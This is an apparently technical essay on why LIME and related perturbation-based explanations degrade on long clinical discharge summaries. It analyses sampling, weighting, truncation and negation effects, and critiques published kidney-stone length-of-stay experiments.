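# Why LIME and similar perturbation-based explanations degrade on long clinical notes

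## Clinical notes, the models that read them, and what an explanation is for

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. For a text classifier, which sorts documents into categories, LIME deletes words from a document at random, records how the classifier's output changes, and scores each word's contribution to the prediction. It is appealing largely because it needs no access to the inside of the model. Hospital notes, which often run to thousands of words, are a hard case for LIME. The words it picks out are frequently "no", "and", a number or a row of underscores. The method, the classifier or the notes themselves could be responsible, and it takes some work to tell which.

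### What a discharge summary contains

Most of the experiments use discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. A summary covers the reason for admission, what happened during the stay and the instructions for going home. The summaries usually come from MIMIC, a family of research databases from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its current collection of notes, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), has 331,794 summaries from 145,915 patients.

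Only part of a clinical note is prose. In *Towards BERT-based Automatic ICD Coding*, Pascual, Luck and Wattenhofer (2021) describe notes as a series of named paragraphs, with abbreviations, misspellings, numbers and irrelevant passages throughout. Between the paragraphs are medication lists and tables of laboratory values, which lose some of their structure when software flattens the note into a single string, as Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Extend and Explain*. A typical line, invented here, might read: "Mr. ___ is a 54M w/ hx of nephrolithiasis p/w L flank pain x2d, Cr 1.8." A doctor easily reads this as a 54-year-old man with a history of kidney stones, two days of pain in the left side, and raised creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function.

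The underscores are an artefact of the research data. To protect patients, Johnson and colleagues replaced each identifier they found, such as a name, with exactly three underscores. These marks have no medical meaning but recur throughout the collection, so a classifier trained on it learns from text that contains them.

Much clinical text is also reused. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes from one Pennsylvania health system and counted a word as duplicated if it fell within a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Duplicates made up 50.1% of all words, and the share rose from 33% in notes from 2015 to 54% in those from 2020. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026)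 had better data on where the text came from, because the hospital's record software logs the origin of every character. In the daily progress notes of junior doctors in one intensive care unit, 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from templates, and the doctors typed or dictated the remaining 16%. A reviewer found at least one copy-paste error in 86% of the notes sampled.

These figures cover all note types together and progress notes in particular, so they may not apply directly to discharge summaries. Much of the copying is also from one note to the next, which repeats a sentence within a document only if the notes are joined. Some of the datasets below do this, combining a patient's notes from many visits into one long chart. This repetition matters for any method that deletes words, as LIME does, because evidence removed in one place may remain in another.

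### How long the notes are

Classifiers work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one like "nephrolithiasis" may be split into several. Stremmel and colleagues observe that these pieces often carry no clinical meaning of their own. Published note lengths depend on the tokenizer and on how much text the researchers removed before counting.

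| Documents | Unit | Typical length | Spread | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III discharge summaries | tokens | median 1,430 | middle half 1,029 to 1,929 | Stremmel and colleagues |
| MIMIC-III discharge summaries | tokens | median 2,500, mean 2,740 | 78 to 18,429 | Pascual and colleagues |
| Optum charts | tokens | median 4,043 | middle half 1,830 to 9,142 | Stremmel and colleagues |

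MIMIC-III, the predecessor of the current database, covers intensive care patients. The two medians for it differ by more than a thousand tokens. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in cleaning and tokenizer, but the selection of notes may also contribute, since Stremmel and colleagues used a subset of 11,371. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) reports a median of 1,388 for the same database, close to the lower figure. The Optum charts, from an American health-services company, are long because they join notes from many visits.

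*A Hybrid Framework with Large Language Models for Rare Disease Phenotyping* (2024) reports that discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV average 1,669 words and range from 87 to 29,684. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 2,000 words for MDACE, a set of records from 302 MIMIC-III admissions in which professional coders marked the text that justifies each diagnosis code. As a rule of thumb, a discharge summary has one to three thousand tokens, though some are much longer.

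### Classifiers and their context windows

*Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (Dai, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2022) describes a modern text classifier as having two parts. An encoder turns the document into a list of numbers, and a much smaller component turns those numbers into a probability for each category. For a clinical note, the output might be "long hospital stay, 0.82".

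The encoder accepts a limited number of tokens, called its context window, and software ordinarily cuts off the rest. BERT, the model behind much of this research, accepts 512 tokens, about a fifth of the median discharge summary by Pascual and colleagues' count. When they predicted diagnosis codes from either the first or the last 512 tokens of each summary, the first 512 worked better. The usual way around the limit is to split a note into chunks and combine the results. Newer encoders accept longer inputs. ModernBERT, which Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, takes 8,192 tokens, enough for nearly any discharge summary. Researchers often set a lower limit anyway to save memory and time.

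If the decisive sentence in a note comes after the cut-off, the classifier never received it, so no faithful explanation can point to it.

### Attribution, LIME and SHAP

An attribution is the score an explanation gives to a word or passage for its part in one prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define an attribution method as one that takes a model f and an input x with d features and returns d numbers that divide the credit or blame for f(x) among the features. They treat attribution as a narrow task within explanation, which also includes rules, examples and counterfactuals, and they distinguish it from causal analysis. For example, a high score for "ureteral" in a prediction of a long stay is not evidence that ureteral procedures keep people in hospital.

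Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply on inputs close to a single document. LIME makes copies of the document with random words removed, called perturbed samples, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model, called the surrogate model, to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as supporting the prediction and "no fatigue" as counting against it. A doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge and decide whether to act on the prediction.

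The same paper describes a second use for explanations, deciding whether to trust the model at all. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset and would have failed elsewhere.

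This example complicates any complaint about LIME on clinical notes, because the list of words looked absurd but was correct. A clinical explanation full of underscores might likewise be an accurate report on a classifier that relies on underscores, and readers can't tell from the list alone whether it is.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method closely related to LIME. SHAP uses cooperative game theory to credit each word with its average contribution across possible combinations of the other words. The paper showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share one additive form. Like LIME, the common model-agnostic versions of SHAP query the classifier on inputs with parts missing or replaced, so the difficulties with damaged notes apply to them too.

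### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the classifier relies on, and plausibility is how well it matches what a human expert would cite as evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend would be better off with an explanation that looked wrong than with a convincing one that has little to do with how the model reached the prediction.

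Medical coding offers a milder case. Suppose a note mentions severe hypertension and, a line later, ACE inhibitors, which are drugs for high blood pressure. A classifier assigns the code for hypertension, and an explanation highlights "severe hypertension". Any coder would find that explanation plausible. But if the classifier relied on the drug, the explanation is unfaithful, and the problem would go unnoticed until the classifier assigned the same code to a patient who takes ACE inhibitors for heart failure rather than hypertension.

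Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure how faithful an explanation is to the model, because people who could tell how the model works would not need the explanation. They also think it is useless to label explanations strictly as faithful or unfaithful, since every explanation simplifies and so fails somewhere. They call for grading faithfulness by degree instead.

One common way to get a degree is to erase the words an explanation ranks highest and watch the prediction. Plotting the predicted probability as the words go one by one gives a deletion curve. If the words matter to the classifier, the probability should fall fast. Take a note to which a classifier gives a 0.90 probability of a long stay, and two rival explanations, with numbers invented for the purpose:

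| Words removed | Following explanation A | Following explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| top word | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| top two | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| top three | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The area under the curve summarizes this in one number. Joining the points with straight lines and dividing the area by the three steps gives (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.225) / 3, or about 0.59, for A. The same calculation gives about 0.85 for B. A smaller area counts as more faithful, so A ranks above B.

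The measure has two weaknesses that matter on long notes. A flat curve like B's can mean that the explanation picked the wrong words, but it can also mean that no three words account for the prediction because the note makes the same point in ten places. Also, every step after the first runs the classifier on a note with words removed, as LIME does, so the test is not independent of the procedure it is supposed to check.

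### The kidney-stone notes

Much of the direct evidence on LIME and long notes comes from one small dataset of 467 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for patients with kidney stones. A group led from the University of Ljubljana trained ModernBERT on these summaries to predict whether a patient's hospital stay exceeded the median for the dataset. Two papers report on this work. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2025) documents the problems, and *TT-XAI* (Miok, Škrlj and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy, a version of LIME that deletes only clinically salient terms.

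*TT-XAI* counts 249 long stays and 218 short ones. At most half of a group can lie above its median, so the long class presumably includes some stays equal to the median. Given up to 1,024 tokens of the original text, the classifier was right 67% of the time in cross-validation, compared with 53% for always answering "long". An explanation of a model this weak may look strange because the model has learned little.

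The papers also report different note lengths, although both describe 467 summaries with the same diagnosis code from the same database. In *TT-XAI* the notes often exceed 6,000 tokens, while in *Challenges* they range from hundreds to over a thousand. Perhaps the lower figure refers to the notes after Miok and colleagues cut them to 1,024 tokens in *Challenges*, but neither paper explains the difference. It matters because the classifier would receive about a sixth of a 6,000-token note but all of a 1,000-token one.

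Miok and colleagues warn in *TT-XAI* that, on long clinical notes, LIME and similar methods can query the classifier on ungrammatical, incoherent samples "that produce diffuse and clinically meaningless feature attributions". Such samples are usually called off-manifold text, meaning they are unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A diffuse attribution spreads its scores so thinly that no small set of words accounts for the prediction.

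That sentence makes several claims. It is easy to show that the samples are incoherent by deleting half the words of a note and reading what is left. Whether the scores are diffuse can be measured. "Clinically meaningless" is a judgement about plausibility, and the newsgroup example shows that such a judgement doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful. The word "produce" implies that the broken samples cause the poor scores, which is the claim that most needs support. *TT-XAI* makes the related claim that such methods become less reliable on long text because deletions break grammar and distort meaning. It cites Jacovi and Goldberg for this, but their paper is an opinion piece about definitions and contains no experiment on long documents.

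## How LIME samples and weights damaged copies of a note

If damaged samples cause the poor scores, it matters how damaged they are and how much weight each one gets. LIME's sampling rule and weighting formula determine both without the classifier, so anyone can calculate them by hand for a note of any length.

### The default algorithm

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the default procedure for text and analysed it mathematically. It runs as follows:

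1. List the distinct words in the note, and call their number d.
2. Draw a number s from 1 to d, with every value equally likely.
3. Pick s of the d words at random and delete every occurrence of each.
4. Run the classifier on what remains and record the probability it returns.
5. Give the copy a weight according to how much of the vocabulary it keeps.
6. Repeat until there are 5,000 samples, then fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probability from which words are present.

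In LIME's source code, the first of the 5,000 samples is the intact note, so 4,999 are damaged. By default, LIME treats any unbroken run of letters, digits and underscores as a word. It finds 17 distinct words in the invented line from earlier, "Mr. ___ is a 54M w/ hx of nephrolithiasis p/w L flank pain x2d, Cr 1.8." The three underscores, which mark de-identified text, count as one word and can receive a high score like any other. The "w" in "w/" (with) and the "w" in "p/w" (presents with) count as the same word. The creatinine value becomes two words, "1" and "8".

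LIME deletes only words and leaves punctuation and spacing in place. If the draw removes "w" and "1", the classifier receives "Mr. ___ is a 54M / hx of nephrolithiasis p/ L flank pain x2d, Cr .8.", in which a raised creatinine of 1.8 has become a normal .8. The same draw removes every other free-standing "1" in the note, whether it belonged to a potassium level or to "1 tablet daily", and all of these share a single score. All occurrences of "no" also share a score, whether in "no fever" or "no hydronephrosis" (swelling of a blocked kidney). The code treats "Pain" and "pain" as separate words, so it can delete one while keeping the other.

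Because LIME draws s first, some copies are almost whole and others almost empty. If it tossed a coin for each word instead, nearly every copy of a long note would lose close to half its vocabulary. Mardaoui and Garreau show that p particular words all survive in a copy with probability (d − p) / ((p + 1)d), which is close to 1/(p + 1) when d is large. A single word survives about half the time, and a given pair survives about a third of the time, rather than the quarter that coin tosses would give. A sentence of twelve distinct words survives complete in roughly one copy in 13, compared with one in 4,096 under coin tosses.

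### Fitting the surrogate model

For copy i, let y be the classifier's probability, π the copy's weight, and z a row of ones and zeros marking which words are present. LIME chooses the coefficients β that minimize

Σ π<sub>i</sub> (y<sub>i</sub> − β<sub>0</sub> − Σ β<sub>j</sub>z<sub>ij</sub>)² + λ Σ β<sub>j</sub>²

The first part is the weighted squared error of the surrogate model. The second is a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, which makes this a ridge regression. By default, λ is 1. Mardaoui and Garreau note that with thousands of samples and a few dozen distinct words, the penalty has so little effect that the fit is close to ordinary least squares.

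The procedure gives sensible answers on simple classifiers. Suppose a classifier returns 1 when the word "food" is present and 0 otherwise. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, given enough samples, LIME's coefficient for "food" approaches 1 and every other coefficient approaches 0. They reach similar results for linear models and for small decision trees that test for the presence of words. When they ran LIME 100 times on restaurant reviews, the scores clustered around the values their theory predicted. But these classifiers use only a document's word counts, adjusted so that common words count for less, so a note with half its words missing is just a shorter list of counts. The proofs don't cover BERT and ModernBERT, which also use the order of the words.

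The proofs also leave out a step that the software performs by default. LIME first fits the regression on every word with a very small penalty and keeps the ten words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative. It then fits the regression again on those ten alone, and the user sees the scores from this second fit. In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues selected the words with the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

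On a long note the second fit can be badly misleading. Suppose a classifier's probability is the share of a note's 600 distinct words that are still present, so the intact note gets 1.00 and a copy missing half of them gets 0.50. Deleting any one word from the intact note lowers the probability by 1/600, or about 0.0017, and a regression on all 600 words would recover that figure. Under LIME's default sampling and weights, a regression on only ten of the words gives each about 0.07, which is more than forty times too large. Copies that keep any one of the ten words tend to have lost fewer words overall, so the regression attributes the effect of the other 590 words to these ten.

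This is a calculation for a toy classifier, not an experimental finding, and real classifiers are more complex. But any classifier whose output changes as text is removed, regardless of what the text says, will shift the displayed scores in the same direction. Users get no warning of this. LIME's guide describes coefficients as changes in probability. For example, if "Host" and "NNTP" score 0.14 and 0.11 towards atheism, removing both should lower the predicted probability by 0.25. In the toy case, that interpretation is wrong for every word on the list.

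### How much a damaged copy counts

To measure similarity, LIME represents the intact note as a row of d ones and each copy as a row with a zero for every deleted word. It then takes the cosine of the angle between the two rows. For a copy that has lost s words the cosine is (d − s) / (√d × √(d − s)), which simplifies to √(1 − s/d). One minus this is the distance, and the weight is

exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

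The bandwidth ν, 0.25 by default, sets how quickly the weight falls as LIME deletes more words. The software calls it the kernel width and sets it to 25 because the code multiplies distances by 100. For a copy with half its distinct words deleted, the distance is 1 − √0.5 = 0.293, and the weight is exp(−0.293² / (2 × 0.25²)) = 0.50.

The table applies the formula to a note with 600 distinct words. The last column gives the expected number of damaged copies, out of 4,999, that lose at most the number of words shown in that row.

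| Distinct words deleted | Words lost out of 600 | Weight | Copies losing this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 0.98 | 500 |
| 25% | 150 | 0.87 | 1,250 |
| 50% | 300 | 0.50 | 2,500 |
| 75% | 450 | 0.14 | 3,750 |
| 90% | 540 | 0.02 | 4,500 |
| 100% | 600 | 0.0003 | 4,999 |

The average copy of this note loses 300 words. Only about 42 of the 5,000 copies lose between one and five words. About eight lose exactly one, so at least 590 of the 600 words are never the only word removed. About eight others lose every word, leaving only punctuation and spaces.

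In a sentence of 15 distinct words, by contrast, about 333 copies would lose exactly one word. The percentage of words removed varies in the same way for both texts, because the draw and the weights depend only on the share s/d. But a tenth of the short sentence is one or two words, while a tenth of this note is sixty, and a copy missing sixty words still gets 98% of the original's weight.

### In what sense the neighbourhood is local

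LIME is meant to give a local explanation, and Ribeiro and colleagues write that the weights capture this locality. Weighting reduces the average share of distinct words missing from damaged copies of the 600-word note from 50% to about 30%, or 177 words. But the roughly 42 copies that lose five words or fewer still carry less than 2% of the total weight, and the intact note, whose prediction the user wants explained, has a weight of 1 out of roughly 2,500.

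Even these figures make the procedure look better than it is. LIME scores a word by comparing copies that have it with copies that don't, and a copy that has lost five words out of 600 contains nearly every word, so it adds little to the comparison for any of them. When d is large, a copy's influence on a word's coefficient in the full regression is proportional to the product of its weight, the share of words it has lost, and the share it has kept. At the default bandwidth, this product peaks for copies that have lost about a third of the vocabulary. Copies that have lost a tenth or less supply around 6% of the total influence, and copies that have lost more than half supply around 24%.

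Mardaoui and Garreau reach a compatible result by a different method. They find that when ν is so large that every damaged copy counts equally, a word's coefficient is roughly proportional to the difference between the classifier's average output on damaged copies that contain the word and the mean of that average across the other words.

The neighbourhood is local in that every sample contains only words from the original note, but the edits aren't small. A doctor who sees "ureteral" at the top of a list will probably think that removing only that word would change the prediction. LIME's estimate is closer to the word's average effect across copies of the note that have lost about a third of their vocabulary. The two effects may agree, and they agree exactly if each word adds a fixed amount to the prediction regardless of the other words, but there is no reason to expect this of a classifier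 that processes words in context.

The weight also doesn't depend on which words are missing. A copy without "the", "of" and eight other function words gets the same weight as a copy without ten diagnoses, although the first may have lost several hundred words of running text and the second perhaps fifteen. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *LIME-LLM*, that cosine distance measures overlap in vocabulary rather than closeness in meaning.

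### Changing the bandwidth can flip a word's sign

Reducing ν would narrow a neighbourhood that is too wide, but Mardaoui and Garreau know of "no principled way" to choose ν, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their examples, a restaurant review, the word "came" has a negative coefficient when ν is about 0.1 and a positive one when ν is above 0.2, even though the review and the classifier are the same. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, also warns that a neighbourhood of a different size can produce the opposite explanation.

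For example (with invented numbers), suppose the word "drain" appears in a note mostly in the phrase "drain removed". In a nearly complete copy, the word indicates recovery and lowers the classifier's predicted probability of a long stay by 0.05. Once more than 30% of the words are gone, "removed" and the surrounding sentences are often missing too, so "drain" suggests a complicated operation and raises the probability by 0.05.

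LIME has to summarize both effects in one coefficient. At ν = 0.1, copies that have lost less than 30% of their words supply about 82% of the influence, and the coefficient is about −0.03. At the default of 0.25, they supply about 39%, and the coefficient is about +0.01. Both coefficients are correct averages of the classifier's behaviour over different sets of copies. A reader who sees only "drain, +0.01" would conclude that the word counted towards a long stay, even though it counted against one in the note as written.

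Reducing ν further reduces the damaged copies' combined weight. For a copy's weight to fall to a half when only six of the 600 words are missing, ν would have to be about 0.004. The 4,999 copies would then have a combined weight of about 50, and the first regression would have to estimate 600 coefficients from them. The penalty, negligible before, would also start to dominate. Mardaoui and Garreau found that scores varied more between runs when they reduced ν to 0.05, even on a review with only 29 distinct words. A narrow neighbourhood therefore needs far more samples, and the number given by their theorem grows steeply as ν shrinks or the vocabulary grows.

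Published descriptions of the kernel width aren't always reliable. Mihaila and colleagues report that they ran LIME with its default kernel width of 0.75, but the default in the text code is 25. The 0.75 is most likely a reporting error, since that number appears in the default for LIME's separate version for tables. If they did pass 0.75 to the text code, a copy of a 20-word sentence missing one word would have had a weight of only 0.003, and their comparison would have involved a very different LIME from the usual one.

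### Deleting words or masking them

LIME can also replace words instead of deleting them, depending on a setting called "bow" (bag of words). According to LIME's documentation, when this setting is on, which is the default, the software removes every occurrence of a chosen word. When it is off, the software treats each position in the text separately and replaces a chosen word with the invented string "UNKWORDZ". The documentation advises turning the setting off only if the classifier uses word order in some way. Every transformer discussed here does, so under this advice, replacing words is allowed but not required for a classifier like ModernBERT.

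Neither option is clearly better on clinical notes. Position-by-position masking can distinguish the "no" in "no fever" from the "no" in "no hydronephrosis", but a note with 1,500 running words and 600 distinct ones then needs 1,500 coefficients instead of 600, estimated from the same 5,000 samples. It also works poorly on copied text. If a note mentions "hydronephrosis" in four places, default deletion removes all four together and shows what the classifier does without the word. Masking one position leaves the other three to supply the same evidence, so each position may look unimportant.

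The replacement string "UNKWORDZ" is itself a problem because it isn't in BERT's vocabulary, so the tokenizer will split it into several meaningless pieces. A transformer's own mask token is a more natural choice, at least for a model trained with that token. Many were, because filling in masked words is a standard way to pretrain an encoder, but generally only a small share of the words were masked at a time.

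Other packages vary in which option they use. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around LIME, turns the bag-of-words setting off by default. ferret, a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, masks words by default, while ELI5 deletes them. Two papers that both report using LIME may therefore have sent the classifier quite different texts, and comparing them means little unless both report which option they used.

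### Deletion brings unseen text into the context window

Deletion has another side effect on long notes, though this is inferred from how deletion and truncation work, not measured. Removing words shortens the text, so ELI5's documentation tells users to supply a replacement string if they want to preserve the total number of tokens.

A classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens misses most of a 2,500-token note, the median length by Pascual and colleagues' count. When LIME deletes half of the note's distinct words, it removes on average half of all the words in the text, leaving about 1,250 tokens, ignoring punctuation. The first 512 tokens of this copy come from roughly the first 1,024 tokens of the original. About half of the text that the classifier now reads was therefore beyond the cut-off when it made the prediction that LIME is supposed to explain.

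By the same arithmetic, text at token 600 moves into the window once a copy has lost about 15% of its words, as roughly 85% of copies have. Text at token 1,024 moves in for about half of the copies, and the very end of the note moves in for about a fifth. The true figures are somewhat lower because punctuation stays in the copies.

LIME may give a sizeable score to a word that occurs only after the cut-off, which should score zero, because the word affected the classifier's output on many of the copies. Scores for common words may also be wrong. If "and" occurs twenty times in the first 512 tokens, deleting it pulls twenty new tokens into the window, whereas deleting a diagnosis that occurs once pulls in only one or a few. Part of the score for "and" may then reflect the text that came in from further down the note. This could be one reason why function words rank so high, though the size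 of the effect would have to be measured.

Classifiers that split a note into chunks avoid the cut-off, but each deletion moves the chunk boundaries, so a sentence that sat in the middle of one chunk may be divided between two.

Replacing each masked word with a single token largely prevents the shift. Masking with "UNKWORDZ" can shift text the other way, because a short word becomes several tokens and pushes text near the end of the window out. The simplest remedy is to truncate the note to the context window before passing it to LIME, so that no unseen text can move in. For a 6,000-token kidney-stone note and a 1,024-token limit, this would remove a side effect that would otherwise be large. A paper that reports explanations of long notes should state whether LIME received the whole note or the truncated one.

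### How KernelSHAP differs

KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP closest to LIME, also fits a weighted linear regression. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* describes LIME's choice of weights and penalty as heuristic and derives a replacement from three conditions. One, local accuracy, requires the attributions plus a baseline to add up exactly to the prediction for the intact input. Another, consistency, rules out lowering a feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The third gives no credit to features that are absent. Only one set of attributions satisfies all three, and a regression recovers it if there is no penalty and a copy that keeps k of M words has the weight

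(M − 1) / ( C(M, k) × k × (M − k) )

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of M.

KernelSHAP's weights are infinite for the intact text and for the empty one, which forces the surrogate model to match the classifier exactly on both. LIME has no such constraint, so its surrogate's output for the intact text can differ from the prediction it is meant to explain. KernelSHAP's weights are also symmetrical, so a copy that has lost five words counts as much as one that has kept only five. LIME gives the first nearly full weight and the second almost none.

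Suppose KernelSHAP draws 5,000 copies of the note with 600 distinct words in proportion to these weights, leaving aside the intact and empty texts. About 820 copies would lose five words or fewer, compared with 42 for LIME, and about 820 would keep five words or fewer, compared with about 50 for LIME. About a third of the copies would lose between 10% and 90% of their words, compared with 80% for LIME.

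KernelSHAP thus has many more nearly intact copies, which is an advantage if broken text is the problem. But it has just as many nearly empty copies and weights them heavily. Every attribution also depends on its baseline, the classifier's output when every word is missing, which no clinical classifier encounters in practice. SHAP's text tools mask tokens instead of deleting them, which avoids most of the movement in the context window, but an almost wholly masked note is still very unlike anything a doctor has written.

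## Ungrammatical samples and what the classifier makes of them

LIME removes a large share of the words from most of the copies it makes of a long note. Critics call these copies ungrammatical, medically meaningless or off-manifold, often in the same sentence, but a copy can have one of these faults without the others.

A copy is ungrammatical if it breaks the rules of written English, clinically incoherent if a doctor could not form a consistent picture of the patient from it, and off-manifold if it is unlike the classifier's training texts. "54M, L flank pain x2d" is ungrammatical, but any doctor understands it and hospital notes are full of such lines. A well-written report on a hip replacement is grammatical and coherent, but off-manifold for a classifier trained only on notes about kidney stones. When "No chest pain" loses its first word, the remaining "chest pain" has none of these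 faults, but it is false of this patient.

Clinical notes are often ungrammatical before LIME deletes anything, so broken grammar alone is a weak objection to its samples. *Characteristics of Finnish and Swedish intensive care nursing narratives* reports that almost no sentence in the notes had a subject and about half had no verb. *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records*, a systematic review, describes consultation notes in similar terms but adds that discharge summaries may use standard English. A discharge summary probably has prose for the hospital course and fragments elsewhere, so to some extent deletion makes the prose look more like the fragments.

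### How quickly the meaning goes

Before weighting, p given words all survive in about 1 in p + 1 copies, so long sentences rarely stay whole. Counting only intact sentences overstates the loss of meaning, since a sentence usually means the same thing without a "the". A more informative measure is how often a copy loses the one word that changes the meaning of a sentence but keeps the rest of it.

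In LIME's copies of a note containing "no chest pain", "chest" and "pain" both survive about 1/3 of the time, and all three words survive about 1/4 of the time. So about 1/12 of copies (1/3 − 1/4) have "chest pain" without the "no", which is one in four of the copies that still mention chest pain. The table uses the same subtraction for other invented phrases, ignoring whether "of" survives. The last column gives the share of LIME's total weight that falls on such copies.

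| Original | Damaged version | Share of copies | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| no chest pain | chest pain | 8% | 11% |
| history of stroke | of stroke | 17% | 17% |
| family history of diabetes | history of diabetes | 8% | 11% |
| Allergies: penicillin | : penicillin | 17% | 17% |
| metoprolol 12.5 mg | metoprolol .5 mg | 5% | 7% |

A past stroke looks current, a relative's diabetes becomes the patient's own, and an allergy looks like a prescription. The dose of metoprolol, a heart drug, falls 25-fold because LIME splits "12.5" at the decimal point and removes the "12", leaving ".5". Weighting does not screen out any of these changes and makes some of them more prominent, because LIME favours copies that have lost few words, and losing one word is enough to reverse a meaning.

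Some deletions do less harm than they seem to. For example, half of all copies lose every free-standing "mg" in the medication list, but a doctor can usually supply the missing unit.

The word "no" is a more serious case because LIME deletes every occurrence of a word together. About half of the copies lose every "no" in the note. Suppose a note denies twelve symptoms, each with its own "no" and each named by a single word that occurs nowhere else. A copy without "no" keeps an average of four of the twelve symptoms, which now read as findings. Weighting raises that average to nearly seven, again because the lightly damaged copies count for more. LIME treats "No" and "denies" as separate words from "no", so many copies contradict themselves, with "denies fever" in one section and a bare "fever" in another.

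A copy of the note with "no" removed may still be a realistic description of a sicker patient. If the classifier then predicts a longer stay, that prediction is sensible for the text it received, and "no" legitimately ranks at the top of LIME's list even though it is a function word.

Deleting a "no" or "not" affects the prediction only if the classifier responds to negation, which is far from certain. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) tested four pretrained encoders and found that BERT-base could not take verbal negation into account at all. Only RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, showed the expected trends on both the main test and the controls. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues found that recent large language models gave the same answer in 37–71% of cases after "not" was added to the question, for example answering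 "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Neither study tested a classifier trained on clinical notes, but both suggest that deleting a negation may barely change the prediction, even when the new meaning would alarm a doctor.

Headings also matter. Kemp, Rajkomar and Dai (2019), in *Improved hierarchical patient classification with language model pretraining over clinical notes*, trained a network that processes words in sequence to predict diagnoses from MIMIC-III records. In the examples they show, the network was most sensitive to the words after the phrase "discharge diagnoses" and ignored mentions of the same disease elsewhere, such as "no family history" of diabetes. A classifier like this uses the heading to determine which mention counts. A one-word diagnosis remains in half of LIME's copies, but the diagnosis and both words of the heading remain together in only a quarter.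 Deleting "discharge" also removes it from "discharge medications" and "discharge instructions".

### The synthetic-note demonstration

In *Challenges*, Miok and colleagues ran the most direct test of damaged clinical text. They wrote a short artificial note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, hypertension and chronic kidney disease who arrives with chest pain and breathlessness. Her blood tests show raised troponin, a sign of heart damage, and the plan is to admit her for observation and intravenous nitroglycerin. LIME generated 500 perturbed samples, and the length-of-stay classifier gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for "long stay".

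One copy that scored 0.778 begins "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease", mentions pain and vital signs, and ends "Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin." LIME counts 17 of the original's 36 distinct words in this copy and so gives it a weight of about 0.46. Some other high-scoring copies had only ten tokens. Miok and colleagues regard this as a fundamental flaw in perturbation-based explanation, because the classifier still gives high scores to text that no longer makes medical sense.

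The example is less damning than it looks. The copy no longer mentions breathlessness, troponin or the admission, but it still mentions a 65-year-old, diabetes, a chronic disease, pain and nitroglycerin. A doctor with only those words to go on might also predict a long stay.

The bigger problem is that Miok and colleagues do not report the score of the intact note. If it was 0.95, the score fell a good deal for the damaged copy and further for most of the 500 copies. If it was 0.40, deleting half the words almost doubled the predicted probability, which would be alarming. The figure of 86 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Under LIME's sampling rule, about 83 of 500 copies of this note would lose six distinct words or fewer. If the intact note scored above 0.75, many of the 86 may therefore have been nearly whole, although the ten-token copies show that some were not.

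The note is also an odd choice for this classifier, which was trained only on discharge summaries for patients with kidney stones. A chest-pain note of about 40 words was unlike the training data even before LIME deleted any words, so the demonstration can't separate the effect of deletion from the effect of an unfamiliar note. A real kidney-stone summary, with scores for the intact text and for a blank page, would have been a much better test. It would also have shown whether the result holds for long notes, where a copy with half its vocabulary still has hundreds of words of evidence.

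### The out-of-distribution argument

The general case against LIME's samples does not depend on this demonstration. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The perturbed samples are off-manifold.
2. A classifier's outputs on off-manifold text are unreliable.
3. LIME fits the surrogate model to those outputs, so the attributions inherit the error.

Mihaila and colleagues write that a classifier learns from natural text, so its predictions on fragments are unreliable and add noise to the surrogate's fit.

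Many of the samples are off-manifold, but to varying degrees. A copy missing 10% of its words may be hard to tell from a hastily written note, while a copy missing 90% is unlike anything in a hospital record. *Noiser* (2025) claims that even minor changes to a text can take it outside the training distribution. That is too strong for clinical notes, where fragments such as "chest pain" are normal.

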